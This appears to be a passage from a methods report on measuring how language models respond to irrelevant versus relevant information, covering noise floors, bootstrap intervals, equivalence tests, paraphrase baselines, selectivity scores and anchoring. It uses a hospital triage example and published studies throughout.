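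Bellibatlu and colleagues also measured how often a model's decisions differ when nothing changes between runs. They had a model take 16 invented patients through triage, tests, prescribing and paperwork, running each case ten times. The decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor maker predicted which models were more consistent. Taking the majority of five replies reduced one model's disagreement between runs by 39%. Always choosing the most probable token eliminated it in three of four models run on the researchers' own machines, but the decisions of a model they accessed over the internet still varied. A hospital therefore has to measure this variation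 on the system and settings it actually uses.

### Estimating the noise floor

A tester cannot calculate the floor from a formula because the true rates are unknown. Zhang and colleagues estimate it with a bootstrap, a method that treats the collected data as a stand-in for the population. For each question, they take the replies to the prompt without added text and draw a random group from them as the baseline, returning each reply after drawing it. They then draw further groups from the same replies and treat them as replies to prompts with added text, so any difference between the groups is due to chance. They calculate instability across all the questions, repeat the process 1,000 times, and subtract the average from the instability they observed in the real data.

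For GPT-5.4 on one set of exam questions, the observed instability was 6.7 points, which is 4.6 points above the estimated floor of 2.1. The floor is much lower than the 12 points in the hospital example because the model got most questions either almost always right or almost always wrong.

Subtracting the floor is only an approximate correction. When the real shift is 50 points, chance will make it look like 60 in some tests and 40 in others, but the average is still about 50, so subtracting the floor makes the estimate too small. The bootstrap can also lead to too little correction. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will answer correctly in all 20 baseline runs about a third of the time, and resampling 20 identical replies produces no variation.

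Worst-tail degradation needs even more care, because the questions whose scores fell most include many that were merely unlucky. For GPT-5.4, the worst tenth of questions would have appeared to lose 10.6 points even if the irrelevant information had no effect. Subtracting this floor gives a loss of 26.2 points. Zhang and colleagues checked this correction by choosing the worst questions from half the runs and measuring their loss in the other half, so that bad luck in the first half would not carry over into the measurement. This gave a loss of 29.0 points, so the result does not depend much on the method.

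A second bootstrap estimates how much the result would change with another set of patients. If a hospital runs 50 cases 20 times in each of two conditions, it has 2,000 replies but only 50 patients. A few sensitive patients may account for most of the effect, and another 50 might include more of them or none. To allow for this, the tester draws 50 patients at random with replacement, keeps every run belonging to each, recalculates the result, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Resampling individual replies instead would treat 20 runs of one case as 20 separate patients, which would usually make the interval too narrow. When the experiment compares two kinds of added text, each draw should use the same patients for both, as Yang and colleagues do, so that differences between patients don't widen the interval unnecessarily.

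### How to support a claim of no effect

There may be a real shift even when a result is not significant, though people often take such a result as evidence that nothing happened. Suppose the hospital's model recommends the first treatment in 14 of 20 runs without an odd file number and in 14 of 20 with one. The observed shift is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −24 to +24 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a change large enough to matter to patients.

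Equivalence testing is the standard way to show that a change is too small to matter. Singh (2026) explains it in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, where the question is whether a compressed model performs as well as the original. The tester first sets a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, and then runs two tests, one to rule out an increase larger than the margin and one to rule out a decrease larger than the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the true change lies within the margin. Checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin gives the same result.

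Such a claim takes a lot of data. Applying Singh's formula to the file number, with a rate of 0.7 and a margin of 5 points, gives

((1.645 + 0.842) × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,040

runs in each condition. The two constants correspond to the 5% level and to an 80% chance of passing if the true shift is zero. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. When a test instead uses many different questions, once per condition, the number needed depends on how often a result changes between conditions. With changes on 12% of questions, the median in Singh's data, a margin of 5 points takes about 300 questions and a margin of 2 points takes 1,855.

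The margin has to be based on the consequences of an error, which statistics cannot determine. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) offers a reasonable example. It sets a margin of 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7. With a 5-point margin, a hospital that sends 10,000 requests a year would accept a net change of up to 500 recommendations. It might well want a smaller margin when the irrelevant detail is an odd file number.

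A detectable effect can still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the languages in four of 12 models. None of these differences was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether models treat pain differently according to a patient's race and sex by changing only the patient's stated identity or name. In the larger of its two studies, which covered 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Every difference in the models' pain ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, which supports treating the ratings as equivalent within that margin. For decisions about opioids, the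 first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so the researchers describe that result as no detected difference, not as proof that there is none.

Another way to make a null result more convincing is to plant an artificial effect and see whether the test finds it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of decisions such as hiring and lending, found no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons. It reliably detected planted effects only when they were larger than the effects in dispute, so its equivalence bounds are better evidence.

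The same reasoning applies to the null controls in the medical allocation experiment, which produced no detectable average shift. If the averages were as precise as the pilot runs suggested, to within about 0.014, their confidence intervals would fit well inside a margin of 5 points. The data would then support the claim that there was practically no shift for that pair of patients.

An equivalence test on an average can miss changes in individual answers. Singh compared 1,707 pairs of results from original and compressed models and found that changes on individual questions were typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 pairs the two accuracies were identical, yet in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

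### Stable averages and unstable answers

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added irrelevant text. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four collections, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (harder still) and SimpleQA Verified (short facts). Each model answered every question 20 times without added text, then another 20 times with it, twice after each of ten blocks of pseudo-words about 10,000 tokens long. The models gave brief explanations but did no separate reasoning beforehand, or as little as their settings allowed.

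Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and question set. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro in percentage points, with the noise floor subtracted from the last two columns.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Mean shift | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
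| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

In the clearest case, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change at all, but its rate of correct answers fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, and gains on other questions made up the loss. Across the eight models, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions accounted for 88% of all the change. Some averages did change. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became 8.5 points more accurate on the science questions with pseudo-words in the prompt, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro became 5.9 points less accurate on the short facts. Low instability can also mean that a model had few correct answers to lose, as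 with GPT-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it originally answered only 3.8% of questions correctly.

Some of the affected questions were very simple. In one, GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 ÷ 2 + 9. In one reply to the prompt without added text, the model first chose 19, then calculated 20 in its explanation and corrected its answer. In one reply to the prompt with pseudo-words, it chose 19 and wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. In another question, it had to pick the "vowel" with no vertical axis of symmetry from options that included both E and Z. Without added text, the model chose Z, which is not a vowel, and with pseudo-words it correctly chose E.

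Different models changed on different questions. The correlation between two models' shifts on MMLU-Pro averaged zero. When each model in a typical pair had its most affected tenth of questions listed, 9% of the questions on either list were on both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Each model's own shifts were fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between the shifts in one half of its runs and those in the other, so noise does not explain the lack of agreement between models. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. Questions on which the model was already unsure did tend to change more, but its uncertainty did not indicate whether the change would help or hurt. So a hospital can't assume that a list of sensitive cases for one model will apply to its replacement.

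Longer text generally had larger effects, though as few as 10 tokens of pseudo-words caused measurable instability. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also affected which questions changed. GPT-5.4's shifts at 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with its shifts at 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those at 10,000, so a pilot test with short text may identify the wrong cases for longer text.

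Ordinary kinds of irrelevant text had similar effects on GPT-5.4. Earlier questions and answers produced the most instability, perhaps because their format was closest to the task's. Pseudo-words produced the most worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro and the least on the short facts, so no kind of text was consistently the most harmful. Different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation between kinds of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on the short facts.

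Reasoning before answering reduced the problem but did not remove it. GPT-5.4 became much steadier when its reasoning setting was raised from none to low, but raising it from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation. At the high setting, most calculation errors were gone, but the model still misread questions and misapplied rules. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The drop was smaller on short facts, from 11.8 to 7.6, as one would expect if reasoning cannot recover a fact the model has failed to recall.

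To see when the sensitivity develops, the researchers tested published intermediate versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Instability appeared gradually during the first and longest phase of training, as the model learned to predict text. Later training on example conversations increased it substantially while changing accuracy only modestly, and training on preferred answers increased it again. Worst-tail degradation was also higher in the instruction-trained versions of two other models than in their basic versions, rising from 13.7 points to 21.3 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 for Gemma 4 12B. Part of Gemma's increase may be arithmetic, because its accuracy rose by 20 points, leaving more room for it to fall. That doesn't explain Qwen's increase, because its accuracy hardly changed.

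These results are consistent with null controls that show no average drift. The null controls in the medical allocation experiment used one pair of patients. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the change came from a minority of questions, so a single scenario could easily fall outside that minority. The null controls also added far fewer than 10,000 tokens and recorded a stated probability instead of a right or wrong answer. They are therefore weak evidence that irrelevant text wouldn't change the recommendation for any other patient. Testing that would require many different patients, with repeated runs for each.

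The study may understate how much one irrelevant document can affect the answers. Its instability measure averages the ten blocks of pseudo-words for each question before dropping the sign, so if one block raises accuracy and another lowers it, the two cancel. An operator's prompt contains only one such block, so this cancellation would not occur. But Zhang and colleagues compared the changes only with random variation between replies, and did not test whether rewording the question would have changed the answers just as much.

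### What rewording alone can do

Yang and colleagues argue that experiments of this kind need to compare any shift in the answers with ordinary variation. Editing a prompt to change a fact also changes its wording, and models respond to wording. To separate the two effects, the researchers use a paraphrase baseline, which consists of prompts reworded without changing the fact.

Their main example uses 919 exam-style medical cases in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance (p = .27). Without the paraphrase comparison, one might have concluded that the model was diagnosing men and women differently in about one case in seven.

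In the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, gender swaps changed 7.4% of answers and paraphrases changed 6.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = .038). This model was steadier overall than the smaller one, but it was the only one to show some response to gender beyond the effect of rewording.

A paraphrase is a fair comparison only if it changes about as much text as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a patient's description, 6% of a model's answers about managing the illness at home changed, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. They therefore had another model, GPT-5.2, rewrite each prompt until, where possible, the share of altered tokens was within half a percentage point of the target. For example, to match a swap that altered one word, the paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one.

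They then applied this baseline to an earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which had compared four models with 36 medical students. Both groups decided whether patients should manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive tests or a referral. Some versions of each case swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the patient sound uncertain or more expressive. The study concluded that changes in gender and style affect models more than they affect clinicians, and warned that this could lead to unfair care.

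That conclusion relied on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to another. It is a poor measure of consistency here because it cannot be high when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a model recommends tests for 99 of 100 patients, and for the same 99 after the edit. The model is perfectly consistent, but its mutual information is only 0.08 bits. A clinician who recommends tests for half the patients, then reverses 20% of the decisions after the edit, equally in each direction, scores 0.28 bits. The models in the study recommended tests almost every time and home care almost never, so clinicians could have scored higher without being more consistent.

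Yang and colleagues reran the gender and style edits on 100 of the cases with two Llama 3.1 models, which gave 120 tests across four edits, three questions, five measures and the two models. Because running many tests at the usual 5% level produces false alarms, they tightened the threshold within each group of 12 tests. Only five tests showed a larger effect than matched paraphrasing. All five involved expressive language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

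Even those five need some caution. Making a patient more expressive often changed more than half of the text, and the paraphrases could not always change as much, which makes it too easy to count ordinary variation as a real shift. The gender paraphrases almost always matched the amount of change they were meant to match, so this problem does not affect the null results for gender.

Random variation between replies would have been a much weaker standard than paraphrasing. In a separate analysis with ten replies per prompt, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than repetition alone, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect beyond paraphrasing. The two analyses used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that some of the instability in Zhang and colleagues' experiment might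 be a general sensitivity to any change in the prompt. If so, the altered answers would be just as much of a problem for an operator, but removing irrelevant text would not stop answers from changing with ordinary differences in wording.

The null results don't rule out a modest effect, because 100 cases may be too few to detect one and the researchers did not test for equivalence. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes a real effect harder to find. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude only that they could not distinguish the effects of gender from those of rewording.

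A more basic problem is that most of these measures ignore direction. Suppose paraphrasing moves recommendations by 10 points at random, up for some patients and down for others, while a patient's gender moves every recommendation by 10 points the same way. The average change is the same size, but only the gender effect is discrimination. In a re-analysis of another test, on decisions such as whether to approve an application, describing a person as Black rather than white raised a Llama model's log-odds of answering yes by 1.0 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. The effect did not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures, but none of them tests for a consistent shift in one direction.

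Yang and colleagues show why a directional test is useful, using short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the gender in a biography changed Qwen3-32B's guess about the person's profession only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But in a regression that tracked direction, changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with almost no chance that this was noise. The guesses seldom flipped because the model was usually very confident. A tester using a null control should therefore report the mean shift with its sign, and also compare the size of the changes with a paraphrase baseline.

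### How analysts' choices alter the result

All these methods assume that the tester has settled on one experiment, but there are many reasonable ways to choose a model, word a prompt, extract an answer and handle odd replies. Singh reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the rule for extracting final answers from the same replies raised a model's measured accuracy from 23% to 57%.

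Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, varied such choices in a test for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it. The experiment used nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of mentioning the number, five questions and two rules for handling extreme replies. Together, these options give 2,430 versions of nominally the same experiment.

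The results ranged from below zero to above 1.0, and a negative result means that estimates moved away from the number. Typical human results are between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could choose versions that showed human-like anchoring in three unrelated models and present this as a robust finding, or choose versions that showed no anchoring.

The full range overstates how arbitrary any one result is. Models may really differ from one another, and answers to some questions may be easier to sway, so analysts' choices don't account for all of the spread across nine models and five questions. Chance will also have widened the range, since some of the highest and lowest of the 2,430 results will be flukes. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models are prone to anchoring. The exercise does show that reporting a few versions can support almost any conclusion,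 and running a few hundred more takes little time or money.

Vaccaro proposes preregistration as a remedy, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. The plan would include the exact model version, the full prompt, the number of runs, the rules for extracting answers and handling refusals, and the main statistical test. It would also list earlier trials, because a researcher who tried fifteen wordings may have kept the one that gave the expected result. A hospital testing irrelevant text should also specify the null control and the equivalence margin in the plan, because a margin chosen after seeing the results can always be made wide enough for the test to pass.

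## Testing whether the model judges the bearing of what it is given

A null control can detect a model that responds to irrelevant facts, but a model that ignores everything will also pass it. Suppose the hospital's model recommends the first treatment for every patient. An odd file number or a line about the patient's family never changes its answer, so it passes every null control. It would also recommend the first treatment to a patient who is allergic to it.

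The hospital therefore needs matched pairs of added facts, one that should change the recommendation and one that should not. If the first treatment is a form of penicillin, the hospital could add "The patient is allergic to penicillin" in one run and "The patient is allergic to cat hair" in another. Both sentences concern allergies, have similar lengths and belong in the same part of a record. A model that changes its recommendation only for the penicillin allergy is probably responding to what the fact means for the decision.

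### Selectivity

Selectivity is how much more a model responds to information that bears on the question than to information that does not:

selectivity = response rate to relevant facts − response rate to irrelevant facts

Selectivity is the share of relevant facts that change a model's recommendation minus the share of irrelevant facts that do. A model that changes its recommendation for 80% of relevant facts and 30% of irrelevant ones scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A model that responds to 10% of relevant facts and no irrelevant ones scores only 0.1, despite a perfect result on the irrelevant ones. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0, as does one that always changes it.

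Medical statisticians know this measure as Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. They usually write it as sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is the share of sick people a test detects and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Here relevant facts take the place of sick people and irrelevant facts take the place of healthy people, so the model with rates of 80% and 30% again scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5.

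The single score doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. A model that responds to half of the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones also scores 0.5, but it errs only by missing relevant facts, whereas the model with rates of 80% and 30% often changes its advice because of irrelevant ones. A hospital should report both rates and count a response to a relevant fact only if the recommendation moves in the right direction.

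Random variation lowers the selectivity score if the tester collects only one reply per condition. Suppose a model recommends penicillin 90% of the time at baseline and 10% of the time after reading about the penicillin allergy, while the cat allergy has no effect. With single replies, the recommendation would change in 82% of the penicillin-allergy pairs and 18% of the cat-allergy pairs, for a selectivity of 0.64. If the tester compares rates over many runs instead, the penicillin allergy shifts the rate by 80 percentage points and the cat allergy doesn't shift it, so the selectivity is 0.8.

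### Questions that market data cannot answer

A tester can also keep the added material fixed and change the question, so that the same facts are relevant to one question but not the other. This avoids having to match two pieces of text. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, used this approach with panels of recent market prices and technical indicators (numbers traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes).

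One kind of question was whether a price would be higher at a later date, such as Bitcoin's in 30 days. The other kind could be answered from the panel, such as whether a certain indicator was above 42.6. For the price questions, the model could give a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline on the grounds that nobody could reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal treats declining as the right choice and counts giving any probability as a commitment.

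Short-term price movements are close to a coin toss, and all the dates fell after the models' training data ended. The models' forecasts were no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The models scored 0.281 with the full panel, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.250.

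On 40 questions about share prices, 12 models committed to an answer in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel. They also committed more often in three other domains, with rates rising from 9.4% to 34.7% for cryptocurrencies, 4.2% to 36.8% for sports results, and 9.1% to 55.7% for rain ten days ahead. The models could read the data, but they often used it on questions it couldn't answer. When the question concerned something visible on the panel, they never declined in 864 attempts and made one error in 859 answers.

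The weather result is the weakest of these because the panel included a forecasting system's probability of rain. Such forecasts are somewhat informative even ten days ahead, so a model that read "24%" and answered 24% may have been right to do so, but Aggarwal's scoring treats that answer as an error. There are also no recorded outcomes for checking the answers to the weather and sports questions.

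Commitment is also a broad measure. Requiring a probability at least 15 points away from 50% would have lowered the rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most commitments were therefore cautious estimates, and the prompt invited the model to make its best call. A client who hears "55%" has not been badly misled, but they may still act on the figure when they would have done nothing if told that the price was unpredictable.

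When the panel visibly held another company's data, the models committed to an answer only 3.5% of the time, less often than when they were given the bare question. This is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but the mismatch gave the models a reason to reject the data without considering whether the question was predictable. The result suggests that in a hospital, a misfiled note may do less harm if it carries another patient's name than if it carries the right patient's name. A null control that uses only notes clearly labelled as another patient's could miss the harm done by notes under the right name.

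### Real panels and invented ones

In a separate experiment with 24 combinations of asset and date, Aggarwal tested whether the panel's numbers had to be true. The false values came from the same asset on other dates, so they looked realistic.

| Condition | What the prompt contained | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Small data block | Real prices, the seven-day change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Real panel | Real prices, a fuller set of indicators and a label for the state of the market | 37.6% |
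| Partly invented panel | Real prices and label, with six indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| Wholly invented panel | Prices, label and indicators all from another date | 36.8% |

The paper labels the 24.5% condition "no panel" in its results and charts, but its method section and prompt appendix list a price header, the seven-day change, an indicator of recent price momentum and a volume ratio for that condition. The 24.5% is therefore the commitment rate with a small amount of real data, and the experiment did not test the question without any data. The wholly invented panel raised commitment by 12.3 points over this small block, which shows the effect of a larger display rather than of adding invented data to a bare question.

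The difference between the wholly invented and real panels was −0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −4.5 to 2.7. That passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, although Aggarwal chose the margin after seeing an estimate. Aggarwal concludes that the presentation of the data, rather than its information content, triggers commitment.

That conclusion should be treated with caution, because the design almost guaranteed similar rates. A wholly invented panel was in effect a genuine panel with the wrong date on it, and the models couldn't know the right values. Even an excellent analyst who couldn't check the figures would treat the two panels alike. The fact that real panels raised commitment at all is stronger evidence of poor judgment, since they also had almost no bearing on the price questions. In a separate test on seven models, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4%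 with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven, which supports the idea that the amount of data matters.

### The models behind the average

The pooled figures combine models that behaved very differently. The table shows commitment on unpredictable questions, in percent, for eight of the 12 models. The last two columns come from the cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions with full panels.

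| Model | Small data block | Real panel | Partly invented panel | Other question set | J in that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2 | 62.5 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12.5 | 33.3 | 86.1 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–100 | 88–100 | 88–100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88–100 | 88–100 | 88–100 | 23.6 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 4–17 | 4–17 | 48.6 | 0.19 |
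| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma committed almost every time, which accounts for nearly all of the 24.5% average with the small block. The three Claude models committed 1.4% of the time with the small block and 40.3% with the real panel, an increase that accounts for about three quarters of the rise in the average. Four models never committed in this experiment, but the scoring program could not read most of the output from one of them, Qwen3.7-plus.

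The Claude models' commitment rate was 40.3% with both the real panel and the wholly invented one. It was 11 points higher with the partly invented panel, so the results don't consistently show that false data is more persuasive. Three models and 24 events are too few to explain why the two invented panels produced different rates.

Labeling any of these models as generally resistant or susceptible would be risky. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 45.8% of real panels in one experiment and on none in the other, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 12.5% to 86.1%. Aggarwal attributes these differences to the different questions used. A hospital would have to measure selectivity on the kind of case it handles.

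No model declined an answerable question, so J here is the share of unpredictable questions that a model declined. A web search counts as a failure to decline, which is why Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.67 even though it never committed to an answer on the unpredictable questions. A high J could also come from a crude rule. The word "will" appeared in every unpredictable question and in none of the answerable ones, so a program that declined every question containing "will" would score 1. Before running matched pairs, a tester should check whether a word or feature of the format alone separates the two groups.

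### Knowing that a fact does not help

Aggarwal also asked the 12 models to classify the share-price questions before acting on them. With the full panel, they labelled the outcome inherently unpredictable 90% of the time. After giving that label, they almost never committed (0.9% with the full panel, 0.4% with the bare questions included). Asking them to classify first cut overall commitment from 54.0% to 10.2% and did no measurable harm on answerable questions.

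Any extra instruction might make a model more cautious, so Aggarwal compared this one with a placebo of the same length that told the model to be thorough and diligent. With the placebo, commitment fell only to 47.6%, and for some models it rose, perhaps because they interpreted diligence as using the data provided. Neither length nor a general call for care can therefore explain most of the original instruction's effect.

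Aggarwal thinks the models can recognise an unpredictable question but don't apply that judgment when choosing what to do. The models' stated probabilities somewhat support this. As commitment rose by 48 points, their average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. In another test, six open models reported how large a predictive advantage they had. Sorting the questions by that number separated answerable from unpredictable ones with 84% accuracy, compared with 68% for the models' own decisions. The 84% uses the cut-off that worked best on the same data, and the 68% counts every web search as an error, so the real gap is probably smaller.

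Asking a model whether a question is predictable also hints that it may not be. Aggarwal had kept such hints out of the main prompt because they suppressed the effect in trial runs, and the placebo contained no such hint. A fairer test would ask for the classification in a separate conversation and compare it with the decision the model made when it wasn't asked to classify. The models still answered the answerable questions, so the hint evidently didn't make them decline indiscriminately. But those questions only required reading a number, and harder ones might have revealed a drawback.

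*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in medical diagnosis. It presented 1,050 cases to nine models one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or submit one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had identified the point at which the findings first ruled out every wrong diagnosis. The tested models that were still waiting at that point gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86, but they often kept waiting. Others submitted far too soon, and Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1% of cases. Delaying premature submissions until the evidence was sufficient improved accuracy on those cases by 30 to 48 percentage points.

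Feng and colleagues also inserted either a repeat of an earlier finding or clinically irrelevant text. Neither version added new clinical information, but the next response differed between them in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Random variation may account for some of these differences.

In 318 of the cases, the researchers compared strong and weak evidence for a particular wrong diagnosis, matched in type and format. The strong version increased the models' belief in the wrong diagnosis more and lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points. The researchers treat this as harm, but a finding that points towards the wrong disease is still evidence for it, so a sensible doctor would also respond more to the stronger version at first. It is more worrying that the misleading finding still moved the models' beliefs when it arrived after the others had already settled the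 diagnosis.

### Training a small model to decline

If a model can already tell whether information is relevant, training might teach it to act on that judgment. Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases included a detailed but useless data panel. Each of those cases was paired with one whose panel gave enough information to answer the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

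The trained model did not commit to an answer on any of the 40 share-price questions, with or without the panel, and it still answered every answerable question. Because there were only 40 share-price questions, the true rate of committing could be as high as 8.8%. Across six training runs, J ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for cryptocurrencies, 0.83 to 1.00 for sports and 0.75 to 1.00 for weather.

To check that the model had not merely learned to decline questions about the future, Aggarwal reversed the usual pattern by writing answerable questions about the future and unanswerable ones about the present. One asked whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, which the model could work out. Another asked about a die that someone had already rolled and covered. The model declined all the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones, though words such as "fair"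 and "covered" may have helped it.

The training worked much less reliably when an unfamiliar prompt asked for a decision and a probability but left no room for reasoning. In one run, J fell to zero in all three domains. Most such losses came from the model searching the web instead of declining, which was useless but misled no one. Accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 89–99% to 46–78%. One run on a slightly smaller training set did worse, giving a probability for all 48 of the cryptocurrency and weather questions that it should have declined.

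Aggarwal concludes that the training holds when the format leaves room to reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt for the share-price questions asked for the decision first and a one-sentence reason afterwards, too late to help the model decide. The prompts also differed in other ways and came with different questions, so an experiment that changed only the position of the reasoning would be more informative.

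### The same number from two sources

Anchoring experiments lend themselves to matched pairs because a tester can keep the earlier number and change only where it supposedly came from. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked six model configurations for 50 factual quantities. Before each question, the prompt gave a number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. It described this number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. For each source, Jhang calculated

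anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] ÷ [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

The logarithms, written ln, make the index depend on ratios, so the same scale works for small and large quantities. An index of 0 means that the number had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates differed by the same ratio as the numbers. If the true value is 90, the numbers are 135 and 60. A model that estimates 99 after the high one and 81 after the low one has an index of about 0.25. Source selectivity is then

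S = index for the reliable source − index for the random source

| Model | Random source | Reliable source | S (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
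| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 (−1.26 to 1.14) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost no weight to a random number but considerable weight to the same number from a reference source, as one would hope. The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too wide to support any conclusion.

Gemini with high reasoning ignored both sources, which may have been the right response. Every reference figure was wrong, so using one could only worsen an answer that was already correct. In a small trial without any added number, both Gemini with high reasoning and GPT-6.1 Sol answered correctly about 80% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol's higher S may therefore come partly from giving too much weight to a wrong source. A better test of judgment would use quantities the model can't determine on its own, where a reliable source should change its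 estimate.

Jhang's second experiment comes closer to this. It described 32 everyday decisions and asked for the probability that one of two options was better for the person concerned. Calling an option the status quo, after stating that the label was random, moved the probability by at most about 3 points on average. The probability differed by 50 to 72 points depending on which option was recommended by an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. Even the smaller models were therefore strongly selective. However, the prompts stated that the labels were random, so the models did not have to work out for themselves that the labels were irrelevant.

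The same experiment shows why testers should judge a remedy by both response rates. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, to see whether this made the models less biased. For gpt-oss-120b, this reduced the effect of informed advice from 50 points to 27, while the effect of the random status quo label went from about −1 point to +4. A tester who checked only whether the model had become less responsive to the prompt would have missed that the drop was mainly in its response to good advice.

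A model may also resist irrelevant numbers because it is confident in its answer, not because it judges them to be irrelevant. Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models and found that confident models resisted such numbers equally well whether their answers were right or wrong. A model that is confident in a wrong answer could therefore pass a null control and still disregard a fact that should have corrected it.

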